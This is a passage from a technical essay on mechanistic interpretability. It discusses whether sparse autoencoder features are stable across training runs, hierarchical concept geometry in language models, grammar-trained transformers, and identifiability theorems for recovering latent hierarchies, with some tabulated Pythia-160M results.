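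The stable features also accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next token. When the researchers repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared, which is good evidence that they reflect something the trained network learned. Automatic descriptions of the remaining features could still score well, so a readable label is only weak evidence of this.

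Although the unstable features differed individually between runs, together their directions spanned roughly the same region of activation space. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 consistently, but each feature in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs thus achieved block-wise but not component-wise recovery, as in factor analysis. In GPT-2, however, the block is so large that we learn little about any single concept from knowing it. The unstable features had an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, or about 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions available.

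Greater agreement can also come with lower accuracy. An SAE with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE of similar sparsity.

### Perpendicular directions

Kiho Park and others proposed in 2024 that language models represent hierarchies geometrically. According to *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026), the proposal is that the direction for "bird" is the direction for "animal" plus a perpendicular component that specifies the kind of animal. Moving from "bird" to "fish" would then change the kind of animal without changing the probability that it is an animal.

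This resembles a structural equation in which a child equals its parent's contribution plus its own noise. But activations along perpendicular directions can still be dependent. The refinement for "dog" is present only when "animal" is, so their covariance is 0.08 in the opening example, whatever the angle between their directions.

The same geometry can have other causes. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) derives nearly perpendicular vectors for unrelated concepts, meaning concepts that are separated in a graph. Two directions being perpendicular therefore doesn't show whether one concept refines the other or the two are unrelated.

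Nava and Wyart trace the hierarchical geometry to word counts. They build on the finding that words close together in WordNet, a database of word meanings, tend to occur near each other in text. If this tendency depends only on the distance between two words in the hierarchy, the directions with the most variation separate broad branches, and those with less variation separate finer ones. For a hierarchy with plants and animals at the second level, and flowers, trees, birds and fish at the third, their fitted curve gives an eigenvalue of about 2.7 for the plant–animal split and 1.8 for both the flower–tree and bird–fish splits. Because the last two eigenvalues are equal, rotating their two directions within the plane they span fits equally well, so even this idealised hierarchy doesn't determine every direction separately.

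They found this pattern in word2vec, a simple word-embedding method, and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B. The geometry is therefore real, but a network can produce it without a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their fitted curve gives some support to tree models, because cosines that fall exponentially with distance multiply along a path, as correlations do in a linear tree. But the curve describes averages over many word pairs, whereas a rank constraint has to hold for the particular features in a block.

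According to *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Park and others found that the vectors for the members of a multi-member category form the corners of a shape that is typically a simplex, such as a triangle for three members. This result fits the single categorical variable in the opening example better than it fits separate yes-or-no children.

### Networks trained on known hierarchies

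Nobody knows the true hierarchy behind natural text, so in *Physics of Language Models: Part 1* (2023), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on strings from artificial context-free grammars, whose hierarchies are known. Such a grammar starts with one symbol and repeatedly replaces symbols with short sequences of others until only tokens remain. Simple probes on the trained networks' hidden states could predict the hidden symbols above the tokens almost perfectly. This is strong evidence that transformers can represent several levels of a hierarchy. But the researchers trained the probes with labels for the hidden symbols, and a discovery method would have to find those symbols without labels.

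Even a grammar's true symbols can violate the independence condition. Suppose the grammar replaces S with either "ab" or "ba", each half of the time. Given S, the first token determines the second. The two tokens become independent only if the latent variable also records which rule the grammar used, but then that variable determines both tokens, leaving them no noise of their own.

The random hierarchy model of Francesco Cagnetta and others (2023) has the same property. It is a simplified grammar with a fixed tree, in which each symbol has m equally likely replacements and no two symbols share a replacement. The data therefore determine every hidden symbol exactly, as some of the nonlinear theorems require, but siblings are generally dependent given their parent.

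Cagnetta and others found that deep networks learn to classify such data from roughly n·m^L examples, where n is the number of classes, m the number of replacements per symbol and L the number of levels. With 10 classes, eight replacements per symbol, three levels and two symbols per replacement, that is about 5,000 examples out of 21 million possible inputs. The networks succeed by learning to treat all the replacements for a symbol as equivalent, which they can do because those replacements have the same correlation with the class. This resembles the step in Kong and colleagues' text theorem that merges combinations with the same implications.

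Later work extended the model to next-token prediction, where networks learn deeper levels of the tree as the training data grow. A 2025 follow-up found that convolutional networks, whose local connections match the tree, improve faster than transformers as data are added. These studies examined what networks learn and how quickly, but didn't test whether a rank search or an SAE could recover the tree from the activations.

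### The case that the conditions hold approximately

Not every feature has to be a pure child, because Silva and colleagues' method discards impure variables. A search could therefore start with stable features and leave out combinations and exclusive categories. The remaining features may come closer to meeting the theorems' assumptions.

For example, suppose 20% of texts are about an animal, and each of these mentions fur, a tail, food and sleep independently, with probability 0.5 for each. If other texts mention none of them, every pair of these features has covariance 0.04, and all the tetrads vanish because "animal" is the features' only common cause. Absorption of "animal" by "tail" wouldn't change these covariances, as long as "tail" is still active on exactly the texts that mention a tail. Absorption should also be less likely here, because if both "fur" and "tail" contained the "animal"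 direction, a text that mentions both would include it twice.

Toy-model studies support a moderate version of this view. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) summarises them as showing that ordinary SAEs find the true features in favourable conditions and fail in specific ways when there is a hierarchy.

There is also a theorem for approximate recovery. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs with unlimited data give almost the same dictionary and the same activations, up to order and sign. They prove this under four main conditions:

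- The reconstruction error is small on almost every input.
- If we take the features active on any two inputs together, decoding almost preserves the length of every combination of them. This is an approximate restricted isometry property.
- For every feature, two independent inputs sometimes have that feature and no other in common. Any two features must also sometimes appear on separate inputs that share no features.
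- The activation strengths vary enough within each set of active features.

The errors shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does, so the guarantee doesn't require a perfect fit. Nelson and colleagues also prove that agreement on the dictionary alone isn't enough, because with some dictionaries two SAEs can reconstruct the data equally well using different active features.

They tested several designs on Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 features. The overlap in the table is the number of matched features active in both runs, divided by the number active in either.

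| SAE | Reconstruction error | Cosine between matched features | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| TopK with negative activations allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| The same, trained towards isometry | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| The same, with a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On artificial data with random feature directions, the last design reached an overlap of 0.997, compared with 0.11 for TopK. On Pythia it had the lowest error but also the lowest overlap. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low overlap to the difficulty of training the design. The theorem and the artificial data show that near-identifiability is possible, but current SAEs are still some way from it on Pythia.

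### Why stable features may still be the wrong ones

A correct hierarchy violates Nelson and colleagues' third condition. If "dog" is never active without "animal", any two texts that share "dog" also share "animal", so "dog" can't be the only feature they have in common. Absorption removes this obstacle because "animal" no longer activates on texts about dogs. The theorem can therefore apply to the dictionary with absorption but not to the correct one, and independent runs could agree almost perfectly on an "animal" feature that leaves out dogs.

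Hierarchical directions also make the isometry condition harder to meet. If the direction for "dog" is halfway between "animal" and a perpendicular refinement, its cosine with "animal" is 0.71. The difference between the two directions then has a squared length that is only 29% of what isometry would require.

Even if the features were correct and stable, the causal arrows would still have to be found, and the rank theorems for finding them assume that the constraints hold exactly. Larger samples make small violations easier to detect. If the second canonical correlation of a block is 0.01 instead of 0, a Bartlett test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference with about 78,500 independent cases. A researcher with activations from a million documents would almost certainly reject the correct rank and might add a latent variable that doesn't exist. A higher threshold would prevent this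 error but would also miss real latent variables with weak effects, and neither Nelson and colleagues' theorem nor the rank theorems specify what the threshold should be.
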